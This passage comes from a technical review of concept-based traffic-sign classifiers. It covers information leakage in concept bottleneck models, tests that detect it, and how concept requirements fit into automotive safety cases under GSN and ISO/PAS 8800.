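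Learned rules can also help when a class has many valid concept vectors. Chen and colleagues compared hand-written rules with a learned probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents how often attributes and classes occur together. With the same attribute detectors, both reached 99.85% on GTSRB. On photographs of 50 animal species, the hand-written rules reached 23.5% and the circuit 68.5%. An animal can have several colours and surface features at once, and the hand-written rules seem to have captured these combinations poorly.

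Training the detectors and the head together raised these figures to 68.5% and 87.3%, compared with 93.4% for an ordinary network. However, joint training lets the class labels influence the concept outputs. Learning rules does not always help either. In the same study, the deep concept reasoner, a head from 2023, averaged only 87.1% on GTSRB, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points over five runs.

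### When to add complexity

Heidemann and colleagues advise against making the class head more complex than necessary. Concept-based classifiers make this advice practical because, as Knab and colleagues point out, developers can separate errors in the concepts from errors in the reasoning that follows. A team can proceed as follows:

1. **Start with a fixed table.** Use nearest-centroid matching and compare hard with soft concepts. If no expert can write the table, learn its rows and have an expert review them.
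2. **Correct the concepts of misclassified images.** Have a person enter the values visible in each image, then recompute the class. If it is now correct, improve the detectors or increase the distance between the confused rows.
3. **Look for identical concept vectors.** If images from different classes have the same correct vector, no class head can reliably separate them, and the team needs another concept.
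4. **Try a more complex head only for the errors that remain.** Start with a linear layer or a small tree, and move to a forest or neural network only if these fail. Keep the new head only if it corrects such errors on new images, and test it on all vectors within two errors of a known correct one.

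## Testing whether the class decision uses the concepts' meaning

A class head that receives soft concepts gets a score from each detector rather than just "present" or "absent". Suppose the detector for "red border" outputs 0.87 for every yield sign and 0.81 for every roadwork sign. Both signs have a red border and both scores are above 0.5, so the detector is correct and the log lists a red border in both cases. But a linear head trained on these scores can compute 100 × (score − 0.84), which is 3 for yield and −3 for roadwork. It can then use the red-border score, instead of the construction symbol, to tell the two signs apart.

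This is leakage, where a concept output gives the head information about the class that is not part of the concept's meaning. The concepts and the class are all correct, but the reason recorded in the log is wrong. If a new camera lowers all red-border scores by 0.06, yield signs score 0.81 and the head classifies them as roadwork, although no concept in the log has changed. Human corrections can also do harm, because entering 1 to confirm the border makes the head return "yield" for either sign.

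### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model with only one of its ten concepts at a time. A single concept gives little information about the arthritis grade, so such a model should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they gave a class head the true value of the same concept.

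| What the class head receives | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Predicted concepts, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than is possible from that concept's true value alone, so its prediction for that concept must have carried other information about the grade. The sequential model also did better than the true value allows for some concepts, with an error of 0.61 instead of 0.70 in one case. This advantage may be partly legitimate, because doctors rate these concepts in whole steps, and a prediction of 1.6 can describe a bone spur more precisely than a rating of 2.

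Mahinpei and colleagues studied leakage in the same year, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. According to Sinha and Zhang, they found that joint training caused significant leakage even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why a concept layer's outputs can carry information beyond their concepts. Training rewards each output if its concept can be recovered from it, but does not penalise other content. In the worst case, one output could encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss.

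One of their experiments comes close to this extreme. The task was to recognise the shape of an object on a robot arm from concepts such as its colour and size, which carry almost no information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model predicted every concept correctly, and the correct shape in 99.9% of cases. Two designs that pass only 0/1 values to the head reached 24.2%. About 75 percentage points of the standard model's accuracy therefore came from leakage, which its perfect concept accuracy did not reveal.

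### Measuring the extra information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the class *y*, in bits. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *y*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces this uncertainty. If *c*ᵢ is the true value of concept *i* and *ĉ*ᵢ is the detector's output, the concepts-task leakage score for that concept is

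CTLᵢ = | *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*) | / *H*(*y*)

Suppose half of the signs are yield and half are roadwork, so the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. The true value of "red border" is 1 for every sign, so it provides 0 bits about the class. The scores 0.87 and 0.81 identify the class, so they provide 1 bit, and the leakage score is 1, the maximum. If the detector rounds its scores to 1, the leakage score falls to 0. The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts.

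A second measure, the interconcept leakage score, compares how much information two concept outputs share with how much the concepts' true values share. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, so the output for grade may include information about stage. But grade and stage have separate clinical definitions, and doctors need an accurate assessment of each to decide on treatment.

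These scores can reveal differences that accuracy does not. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of 3D shapes, giving the concept loss ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both models predicted every concept and class correctly. When the concept outputs were replaced with the true values, the model with the higher weight stayed as accurate as a head trained on true values, while the model with the lower weight was 67 percentage points less accurate than that head. The lower-weight model also had higher leakage scores. Across six artificial datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this accuracy gap ranged from 0.55 to 0.84. For independently trained models with hard concepts, both scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

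Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage increased when the concept loss had little weight and when the outputs could express more than the concept requires. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in all nine comparisons, and using a linear head that could not represent the correct rule increased it in seven of nine. A linear head cannot represent the rule "exactly one of two arrows", so joint training would favor arrow detectors that encode the answer in their scores.

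A low concepts-task score doesn't prove that the class depends on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* reports scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one, each trained once. An energy-based model, which rates how well image, concepts and class fit together, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so class information didn't have to pass through them.

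A high score shows that an output contains extra information about the class, but the head may ignore that information. The formula uses an absolute difference, so a poor detector that loses information about the class also gets a positive score.

Almudévar and colleagues instead measure how much information the concept layer contains about a feature they deliberately left off the concept list. They train one small network to predict this feature from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from the true concepts and the concept layer together. In the robot images, the layer of a standard concept bottleneck model removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about the object's horizontal position, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary network. It also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. On CUB, the figure was 3.8% for both kinds of network,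 so the concept layer had filtered out nothing measurable. An engineer can use this method to check for a suspected shortcut, such as orange barriers behind roadwork signs, but someone first has to label the barriers.

### Retraining on shuffled concept labels

Another test checks whether the model still works when the concepts are meaningless. The tester gives each training image the concept vector of another, randomly chosen image, keeps the class labels unchanged and retrains the model with the same settings. The concepts are as frequent and as correlated with each other as before, but they no longer describe the images. If the class decision depends on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance.

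Park applied this test to Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models in November 2026, using photographs of 100 kinds of objects and 892 concepts. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy after training on shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|
| Latent class model (hard concepts) | 1.0% |
| Standard model with hard concepts | 1.0% |
| Stochastic model, which also models correlations between concepts | 5.0% ± 1.9 |
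| Label-free model | 65.3% |

The label-free model gets its concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from people. It reached 64.8% accuracy with the correct labels, so scrambling them made essentially no difference. The model is trained sequentially, and its linear head receives continuous concept values. Shuffling the labels removes the meaning of these values, but they are still hundreds of different combinations of image features, and the head can predict the class from them. Sequential training keeps the class labels from influencing the concept detectors, but it does not ensure that the head uses the concepts' meaning if the head learns from continuous values.

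The comparison is somewhat unfair to the label-free model. The model normally discards concepts that its outputs match poorly, but Park had to switch off this check because it would have removed every concept. In ordinary use, the developers would have noticed the problem.

For traffic signs, the tester has to shuffle concept vectors between photographs, not between rows of the table. If yield and roadwork swapped rows, each class would still have its own vector, and a network could learn the new table perfectly. The chance level also differs because some signs are more common than others, so the level to beat is the accuracy of a model that always returns the most common sign.

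The tester has to train a new model, so the test checks the design and its training settings. The classifier in the car could still have a fault that the retrained copy lacks. The test also can't reveal that a stop module recognises octagons, because shuffling breaks the link between octagons and the stop label too.

### Remedies and their costs

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the decimals. In Park's experiments, standard models with hard concepts were 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points less accurate than those with soft concepts on three sets of photographs. As with the traffic signs, part of this loss comes from discarding legitimate uncertainty, for example about a blurred digit.

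The loss can be much larger if the head is too simple for the rule. On one artificial task, Parisini and colleagues' linear head reached 99.8% with soft concepts and 85.4% with hard ones, because leakage in the soft concepts made up for the head's weakness. An engineer who sees such a gap should try a more flexible head before giving up hard concepts.

Hard concepts can still leak information through detector errors. If a detector wrongly reports a digit 5 mainly on one type of sign, a head trained on its outputs can learn to treat this error as a mark of that sign. Independent training prevents this because it trains the head only on true concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three training schemes that delivers the promised benefits of concept bottleneck models. However, as the tests with altered birds showed, independent training does not guarantee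 that a detector has learned the right feature.

A fixed table gives the same protection without any training. Yield and roadwork both have a 1 for "red border", so a score of 0.87 adds 0.13 to the distance from each row and cannot favour either sign. A modular traffic sign classifier with a nearest-centroid head can therefore keep the accuracy of soft concepts without letting the head learn a hidden code.

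For joint training, Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each output towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. These targets are scores that the network later converts to probabilities. Probabilities of 0.81 and 0.87 correspond to scores of about 1.45 and 1.90, and the penalty pulls both towards 3, a probability of 0.95. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which obscures a difference as small as 0.45.

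At its strictest setting, the method removed all measurable leakage on the robot images, and accuracy fell to 24.9%, about what the concepts can support. On CUB, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, and the reduction in uncertainty about unlisted features fell from 3.8% to 2.4%. On small photographs of ten everyday classes, accuracy fell by 3.3 points, but the reduction in uncertainty fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. The method is therefore less dependable on photographs than on simple artificial scenes, and a team that uses it would have to measure the remaining leakage.

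Side channels take the opposite approach by giving the model extra outputs with no assigned meaning, which the head receives alongside the concepts. These outputs carry the information that the concepts don't capture, so an engineer can at least measure how much accuracy depends on it. But the head may rely on them so heavily that the concepts hardly affect the class decision.

The extra outputs can also contradict a corrected concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that these outputs usually stay the same when a person changes a concept. The paper's model learns how concepts and extra outputs vary together and uses this to update both. If a concept score has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with an extra output, raising the score by 2 raises the expected value of that output by 0.5 × 2 = 1. The paper reports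 that the model is more accurate than competing models on tasks with missing concepts, and that corrections remain effective. However, the extra outputs still have no names, so nobody can write a requirement for what they should detect.

### Whether an incomplete list justifies leakage

Most of these remedies work well only if the listed concepts are enough to determine the class. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that they usually aren't, because labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which features a task will need. If a list for classifying animals omits scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. This limits its accuracy, and users tend to reject an inaccurate model even if its explanations are good. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the missing information has to reach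 the head, and that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

Leakage counts as benign in this account if it meets two conditions. Let *C* be the true concepts, *R* the extra information in the model's outputs, *X* the image and *Y* the class. The first condition, sufficiency, is

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

This means that *R* supplies everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. The second condition, localisation, requires the information about each concept to be in a known part of the output, which a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both conditions, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the class error after all concepts are set to their true values.

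The paper proves that minimising this term leads to sufficiency, assuming localisation. To justify that assumption, Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and supports the hypothesis with experiments.

The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model has these 22 concept outputs plus a side channel of 500 free outputs, and is trained with the additional loss term. It classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the side channel. The two models detected the concepts about equally well.

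Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's linear head used for a species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two models that differed only in their random starting values (4.45). Without the additional loss term, the overlap fell to 2.01. A head with access to 500 free outputs can therefore still give most weight to the same concepts as a model without leakage. This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always make a model ignore its concepts.

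It is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete. For at least a quarter of the test birds, only the model with the side channel was right, so something outside the 22 concepts must have affected the decision. Five large weights don't show how much the free outputs contribute, because hundreds of small weights can add up to more. The deciding feature may have been an unlisted wing marking or the water behind a gull. An engineer would have to accept the marking and reject the water, but the model doesn't identify which feature it used.

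Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and changed conditions are legitimate safety concerns and does not try to refute them, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Espinosa Zarlenga also calls many claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because there is no agreed measure of interpretability. A safety case can avoid this difficulty by making the narrower claim that the class depends on the image only through the meaning of the listed concepts. This claim is false if leakage affects the decision.

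Parisini and colleagues had drawn a stricter conclusion a year earlier. They consider a task unsuitable for a concept-based approach with a given dataset if even complex heads cannot reach the required accuracy from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

Developers of traffic-sign classifiers have little reason to accept leakage. Every class has its own row in the table, and if two signs are too similar, the team can add a concept, as Heidemann and colleagues did with the direction of the triangle. Where nobody can complete the list of concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga is right that banning leakage has a drawback, since a classifier that is wrong more than half the time is not safe either. An explicit side channel is then preferable to information hidden in concept scores. In the safety case, developers have to treat that channel as an ordinary neural network with its own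 tests, and they can use the concepts to explain only part of each decision.

### Tests to ask for

An assessor can test whether the head relies on the exact concept scores or only on which side of 0.5 they fall. The assessor selects clear photographs in which every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5. For each concept, the assessor then randomly shuffles the scores among the signs that have it, and separately among the signs that don't. A yield sign may now have a red-border score of 0.81 and a roadwork sign 0.87. Every score is still on the correct side of 0.5, so the class should stay the same. A nearest-centroid head with a fixed table always passes, because the correct row stays the nearest. The linear head from the example at the start would fail.

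The other tests cover different routes by which information can reach the class.

| Test | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange scores between images with the same concept value | The class changes | Leakage through wrong concept values, which the selection of clear images excludes |
| Train a head on true concept values and compare it with the classifier | The classifier is more accurate | Any leakage when the concepts fully determine the class, as they do for traffic signs |
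| Give the classifier's own head the true concept values | Accuracy falls, or stays below that of a head trained on true values | Leakage in a model trained to work well after corrections |
| Retrain on shuffled concept labels | Accuracy stays above chance | Faults specific to the model in use; shortcuts between concepts |
| Compute the two leakage scores | They exceed those of a hard, independently trained version | Information that only a combination of outputs reveals; routes that bypass the concepts |
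| Replace the side channel's outputs with their averages | Accuracy falls sharply | Which features the channel uses |

The second test takes the least effort, and a team can run it before training any detectors to check whether its concept list is complete. For a traffic sign classifier with a learned head, exchanging scores and retraining on shuffled labels are more informative. A stop module that recognises octagons could pass every test in the table, so the assessor also needs results from tests that remove or replace the concept in the image.

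Parisini and colleagues give a rule for comparing models' leakage scores but don't define an acceptable level. One model leaks more than another if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. The assessor should therefore ask the developers to train a hard, independent version of the same classifier as a baseline. If the baseline is about as accurate as the proposed model, the developers have no good reason to keep the leakage.

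## Writing concepts into a safety case

Accuracy figures, removal tests and leakage scores help get a classifier approved only if an engineer can connect each to a safety claim. Concepts allow more precise claims, because a requirement can refer to the symbol on a roadwork sign as well as the sign's class. The engineer still has to show that these claims are true, and concepts provide little new evidence for some of them.

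### Drawing the argument

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines its symbols. A rectangle contains a goal, a claim such as "The classifier detects roadwork signs on motorways". A parallelogram contains a strategy, which explains how smaller goals support a larger one. A circle contains a solution, a reference to evidence such as a test report. Other symbols show a claim's context, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for its wording.

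Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to whatever supports it. They must not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. Every goal has to be a full sentence that is true or false, such as "The symbol detector finds at least 99.9% of construction symbols", rather than a phrase like "Concept accuracy".

An arrow from a goal to a test report represents the claim that the report is enough to establish the goal. That claim can be wrong even if the drawing follows every rule, and SCSC states that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. For example, an engineer could place a 99.9% test result under the goal "The detector recognises the construction symbol", even though the detector might be responding to orange barriers. The 2021 version added ways to draw objections to an argument and to attach reasons for trusting a particular step.

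### Two trees for neural networks

Schwalbe and Schels laid out a safety argument as a tree, with a separate branch for concepts. The top goal is that a system based on a neural network is acceptably safe to operate. Below that, one part of the argument covers the development process and another covers the finished product. The process part includes splitting the network into modules, because they expect the effort of arguing safety to grow exponentially with the network's size.

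For the product, the engineer has to show that systematic faults are improbable and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates those that remain. Schwalbe and Schels support the first claim with three goals: the network performs safely on a representative test set, withstands relevant disturbances, and uses the correct concepts and relations. A network that classifies speed limits, for example, has to be able to tell digits apart. They include the third goal because they consider the range of possible images too complex for testing alone.

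The goal about concepts is to show that the network uses the essential concepts and reasons sensibly with them. A concept-based classifier with a fixed table makes the reasoning easy to defend, since a reviewer can read every row. This design gives much less support to the claim that the network uses the essential concepts, which still depends on tests of what each detector has learned.

Burton and Herd's tree, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, starts from the ways in which a correctly running system can fall short. The top goal, G1, is that the system meets its safety requirements in a defined context. It rests on assumptions about the inputs and the rest of the vehicle, and on a separate argument about hardware faults. Five goals support it:

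- G2: The team has dealt with gaps in the specification.
- G3: The training and test data are sufficient.
- G4: The design can meet the requirements.
- G5: Tests show that the trained model meets them.
- G6: The system detects and mitigates remaining weaknesses during operation.

Burton and Herd also ask why anyone should trust the context, the evidence and the inferences in such a tree. Suppose an engineer claims that the classifier finds the construction symbol. However high the test score, a critic could still ask whether the symbol in the specification matches the signs on the road, whether the test labels were correct, and whether finding the symbol is enough to keep the car safe.

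### Requirements for a roadwork sign

Costa de Araujo and colleagues build on Burton and Herd's tree. Their top requirement for the construction zone assistant is that the classifier detects roadwork signs. For an ordinary network, they refine it into a minimum recall and a minimum precision for the roadwork class. A concept bottleneck model lets them add four requirements, each setting a minimum recall on roadwork signs for one concept: the white main colour, the red border, the triangular shape and the construction symbol. They also suggest measuring whether the model correctly reports that a roadwork sign has no digits.

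The paper leaves every threshold as an unspecified number *θ* between 0 and 1 and doesn't report the measured recall for any of the four concepts. Its example therefore shows how to write such requirements but not whether the model meets them.

Meeting all four would not guarantee that the classifier recognises the sign. If each detector misses its concept on 1% of roadwork signs and the misses never coincide, 4% of the signs lack at least one concept. The other 39 outputs can also report something that isn't there. If the class head is right whenever all 43 concepts are right, the share of missed roadwork signs is at most

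(sum of the four miss rates) + (sum of the 39 false-alarm rates),

with all rates measured on roadwork signs. To guarantee that the classifier misses no more than 1%, the engineer could allow each of the 43 outputs an error rate of about 0.023%. This is stricter than necessary, since errors often coincide and the head tolerates some of them. But without limits on false alarms, the four requirements guarantee nothing about the class.

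The requirements also apply only to images of roadwork signs, so a "red border" detector that always outputs 1 would meet its requirement, and one that responds to the construction symbol could too. An engineer should therefore add a maximum false-alarm rate on signs without a red border and a test on roadwork signs with recoloured borders.

### The cost in accuracy

The concept detector in this study is an EfficientNet V2, a standard image network pretrained on other images. The class head is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units that receives only hard concepts. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the two parts sequentially. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as the concept detector. They trained each model 50 times with different random starting values and tested it on the original GTSRB test set of 12,630 photographs.

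| | Concept model, mean | Ordinary network, mean | Concept model, best run | Ordinary network, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision, averaged over classes | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall, averaged over classes | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

The mean accuracies differ by only 1.72 percentage points, but the concept model misclassified about 336 photographs, 2.8 times as many as the other model's 119. Its average recall for roadwork signs was about 2% lower.

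Costa de Araujo and colleagues give two explanations for the gap between the concept model and the ordinary network. First, they used hard concepts to avoid leakage, but these discard the detectors' uncertainty. Second, the model needs further refinement, for example in its architecture, training or choice of concepts. They take the smaller gap between the best runs as a sign of this. The gap shrinks from 1.72 to 1.40 percentage points, but the ratio of errors grows, with the best concept model making 4.1 times as many errors as the best ordinary network.

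Hard concepts are a plausible cause of the accuracy gap in Costa de Araujo and colleagues' design, since soft ones raised the accuracy of Heidemann and colleagues' fixed-table classifier by almost as much. Chen and colleagues' hand-written rules matched an ordinary network on their own division of the GTSRB photographs, so a concept-based design doesn't always lose this much accuracy. But a team that copies Costa de Araujo and colleagues' design should expect the extra errors, and its safety case has to show that they are harmless or easy enough to catch.

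### Reading the alignment matrix

To check whether the class follows from the concepts, Costa de Araujo and colleagues count how often each is right.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Class right** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Class wrong** | 0 | 285 |

These counts give an accuracy of 97.74%, so they don't come from the best run, which had only about 234 errors. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call a model internally coherent if most images fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. They conclude that this model supports traceable safety arguments.

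Zero errors on the 12,288 photographs with correct concepts is weaker evidence than the number of photographs suggests. The concept labels come from the table, so whenever all concepts are right, the head receives the correct class's row. A trained head always returns the same class for the same 0/1 vector, so if it got the row for yield wrong, it would misclassify every yield sign with correct concepts. The photographs therefore test the head on at most 43 different inputs, which are probably also the most frequent ones in its training. A short program could run the same check without photographs by giving the head each row of the table.

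The right-hand column shows that when at least one concept was wrong, the class was wrong in 83% of cases. The head thus tolerated few concept errors, as expected when many rows of the table differ in only one or two concepts.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues are concerned about the 57 photographs that were classified correctly despite a concept error, because the listed concepts don't fully explain those decisions. Some tolerance of concept errors is useful, since rows are spaced apart so that errors can be corrected. Their example is less reassuring, because the detected concepts fitted two signs with opposite meanings equally well. The model correctly classified an "end of speed limit 80" sign despite falsely detecting a red border. With that border, the vector is one concept away from the correct row and also one concept away from the row for "speed limit 80", which has a red border but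 no diagonal stripes.

A coherent matrix doesn't show that the network detects concepts. A network that recognises each sign as a whole and looks up its row would produce the ideal pattern, with every image in the top-left or bottom-right cell. An assessor can look for this behaviour by counting how many of the wrong vectors exactly match another class's row.

### The missed roadwork sign

In the best run, the model misclassified only one roadwork sign. It labeled the sign "yield" because it missed the construction symbol and the remaining concepts exactly matched those of a yield sign.

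The concept values show that the symbol detector failed and that the head responded correctly to what it received. The obvious next steps are to improve the detector or change the concept list.

Having only one miss isn't strong evidence that the model is safe. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one roadwork sign in 1,000, a team must test it on about 3,000 independent photographs of such signs without a miss. The GTSRB test set averages 294 photographs per class. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also picked the best of the 50 runs by its results on this test set, which makes that run look better than it would on new photographs.

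They propose five rules for catching errors at run time. The model must detect exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour, three digits and three symbols. The table applies these rules to the four signs they discuss.

| Sign | Class returned | Concept errors | Hamming distance | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | Construction symbol missed | 1 | None |
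| End of speed limit 80 | Correct | Red border falsely detected | 1 | None |
| Priority road | No entry | All three concepts missed | 3 | Two (no main colour, no shape) |
| Ice warning | Keep right | Four concepts missed, three falsely detected | 7 | None |

No rule about the detected concepts could have flagged the roadwork sign, because its concept vector was identical to that of a real yield sign, which the rules have to accept. If upward and downward triangles had been separate concepts, the same detection error would have produced a vector that matches no sign.

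The rules are also very loose. If the 43 concepts are divided as in Heidemann and colleagues' original list, the rules allow four main colours, four shapes, three options for the border, 93 sets of digits and 2,626 sets of symbols. These combine into about 11.7 million permitted vectors, of which only 43 describe a sign. A safety case needs to include how many of the 285 errors the rules would catch and how many correctly classified signs they would reject, but Costa de Araujo and colleagues report neither number.

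The ice warning also passes all five rules. The model missed all of the sign's concepts and predicted blue, round and an arrow to the bottom right, which together describe "keep right". Seven unrelated errors would rarely produce such a plausible sign, so the network may have recognised the wrong sign as a whole. But the photograph is badly degraded, and one example isn't enough to tell.

### Hamming distance as a measure of severity

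Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose measuring the severity of a failure by the Hamming distance between the detected and correct concept vectors. By this measure, the missed roadwork sign has the lowest possible severity for an error, although it is the failure that the construction zone assistant must avoid. The "end of speed limit 80" sign gets the same value even though the model classified it correctly.

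The distance measures how badly the concept detection went, but not how dangerous the error is, because that depends on what the car does with the class. An engineer who reviews errors in order of distance would therefore reach the missed roadwork sign last. The distance can still help a team find degraded photographs or serious detector failures, as it did with the ice warning.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) directly assigns a severity level of 0, 1 or 2 to every possible confusion between two GTSRB classes, with 2 for the most dangerous. Mistaking a speed limit of 20 for 120 is at level 2, although the two signs differ in only one digit. Setting these levels requires judgement, and a team has to adapt them to its own vehicle. For the construction zone assistant, any confusion that makes the system miss a roadwork sign belongs at level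 2. The team can then reserve the Hamming distance for finding dangerous confusions that a single concept error can cause.

### Which claims gain evidence

Costa de Araujo and colleagues list contributions to four of Burton and Herd's goals (G2, G4, G5 and G6) and suggest that concept labels also help to analyse the data. Their results support some of these contributions much more strongly than others.

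| Goal | What concepts contribute | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **G2, specification** | A written definition of each sign that experts can review before training | Weather, viewing angle, dirt and hidden parts of the sign |
| **G3, data** | Counts of images for each concept | Labels for individual photographs, since counts based on class labels add nothing to the class counts |
| **G4, design** | A class decision that depends only on 0/1 concept values | Evidence of what the detectors have learned |
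| **G5, performance** | More requirements to test | Thresholds, results for each concept and an answer to the higher error rate |
| **G6, operation** | Rules that can flag implausible combinations | The share of dangerous errors that the rules catch |

Of the parts of a safety case, the specification benefits most from concepts. A reviewer can notice that the roadwork and yield signs differ in only one concept before anyone has trained a network. But Costa de Araujo and colleagues overstate the benefit when they describe concepts as a way to fully specify the images. Their list specifies the design of a sign but not how it looks in rain or behind a branch, where the classifier still has to recognise it.

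Concepts also help with failure analysis, as the missed roadwork sign shows. This matters for every goal, because Burton and Herd use such analyses to find new requirements and decide what to improve in the next round of development.

The study gives much less support to the claim that the system is safe. Burton and Herd ask for evidence of the types and proportion of remaining errors that a protective measure can handle, but the study shows its rules working on only one example that they catch. It also does not test whether the detectors respond to the concepts they are named after. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts threaten their method for this reason, and that the concept detector remains a black box.

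*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes 7,227 generated images of traffic signs that combine a shape, a colour and a symbol, whether or not such a sign exists. They include a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign and a yellow, triangular sign for a speed limit of 100. A detector can't use the octagon to predict the word "stop" on these images, so its results would be direct evidence for Schwalbe and Schels's claim about essential concepts.

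The images don't separate all the concepts in the roadwork requirements. "White with a red border" is a single colour in the images, so a red border never appears without a white sign. To test the two concepts separately, a team would have to add images with red borders around other colours.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

The roadwork example leaves thresholds open, which would not be enough for ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins (2025) applies the document to a stop sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI. The stop sign example uses about 52,000 photographs of 43 German sign classes and an ordinary detection network without concepts.

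The engineers in Hawkins's example first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs it will pass, how many camera frames show each sign and how far the car needs to brake. They therefore require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. They also limit false detections and allow a position error of at most 1.2 metres. For testing, they translate these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines recall, precision and location. The detector must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with up to half of the sign hidden.

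A concept requirement needs the same kind of derivation. The team should be able to explain why the symbol detector may miss 0.1% of construction symbols and not 1%, and state whether the limit applies to single frames or whole encounters with a sign. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss a symbol in three frames in a row only 0.0125% of the time. But a branch covering the symbol may cause the detector to miss it in all three.

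Hawkins lists several demands of ISO/PAS 8800 that affect how a team writes and tests concept requirements:

- Each refined requirement has to trace back to a higher-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of functional insufficiencies. A requirement for the construction symbol could trace back to the confusion with "yield".
- Every test case needs a criterion for passing or failing, so "recall of at least *θ*" is incomplete until *θ* has a value.
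- The team has to test components separately where possible and then test the integrated system. This suits a modular concept model, but passing every module test isn't enough.
- Verification has to provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions. Tests that remove a concept from the image, and tests for leakage, belong here.
- The team has to report any part of the input space in which the classifier doesn't meet its requirements, so that the rest of the vehicle can compensate.

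In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development create the verification data. They add difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. For a concept-based classifier, they should also add signs that differ in only one concept from signs they would be dangerous to confuse with.

ISO also expects teams to re-evaluate the argument periodically after release. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses discovered during operation are among the recommended sources of new safety requirements. If a detector misses a roadwork sign in operation, the team should therefore add a new requirement as well as repair the detector.

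ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply the error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for each AI component. The paper argues that such targets don't exist for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. The construction zone assistant relies on a similar handover, so its developers may have to derive their own targets before they can fill in *θ*.

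### Tracing an error from cause to hazard

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness, which causes an error that spreads through the system. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) derived 19 criteria for explanations from this document and three others, then checked which of six kinds of explanation could meet them. They argue that a list of influential features, however accurate, can't serve as evidence of a causal chain because it doesn't link causes to effects.

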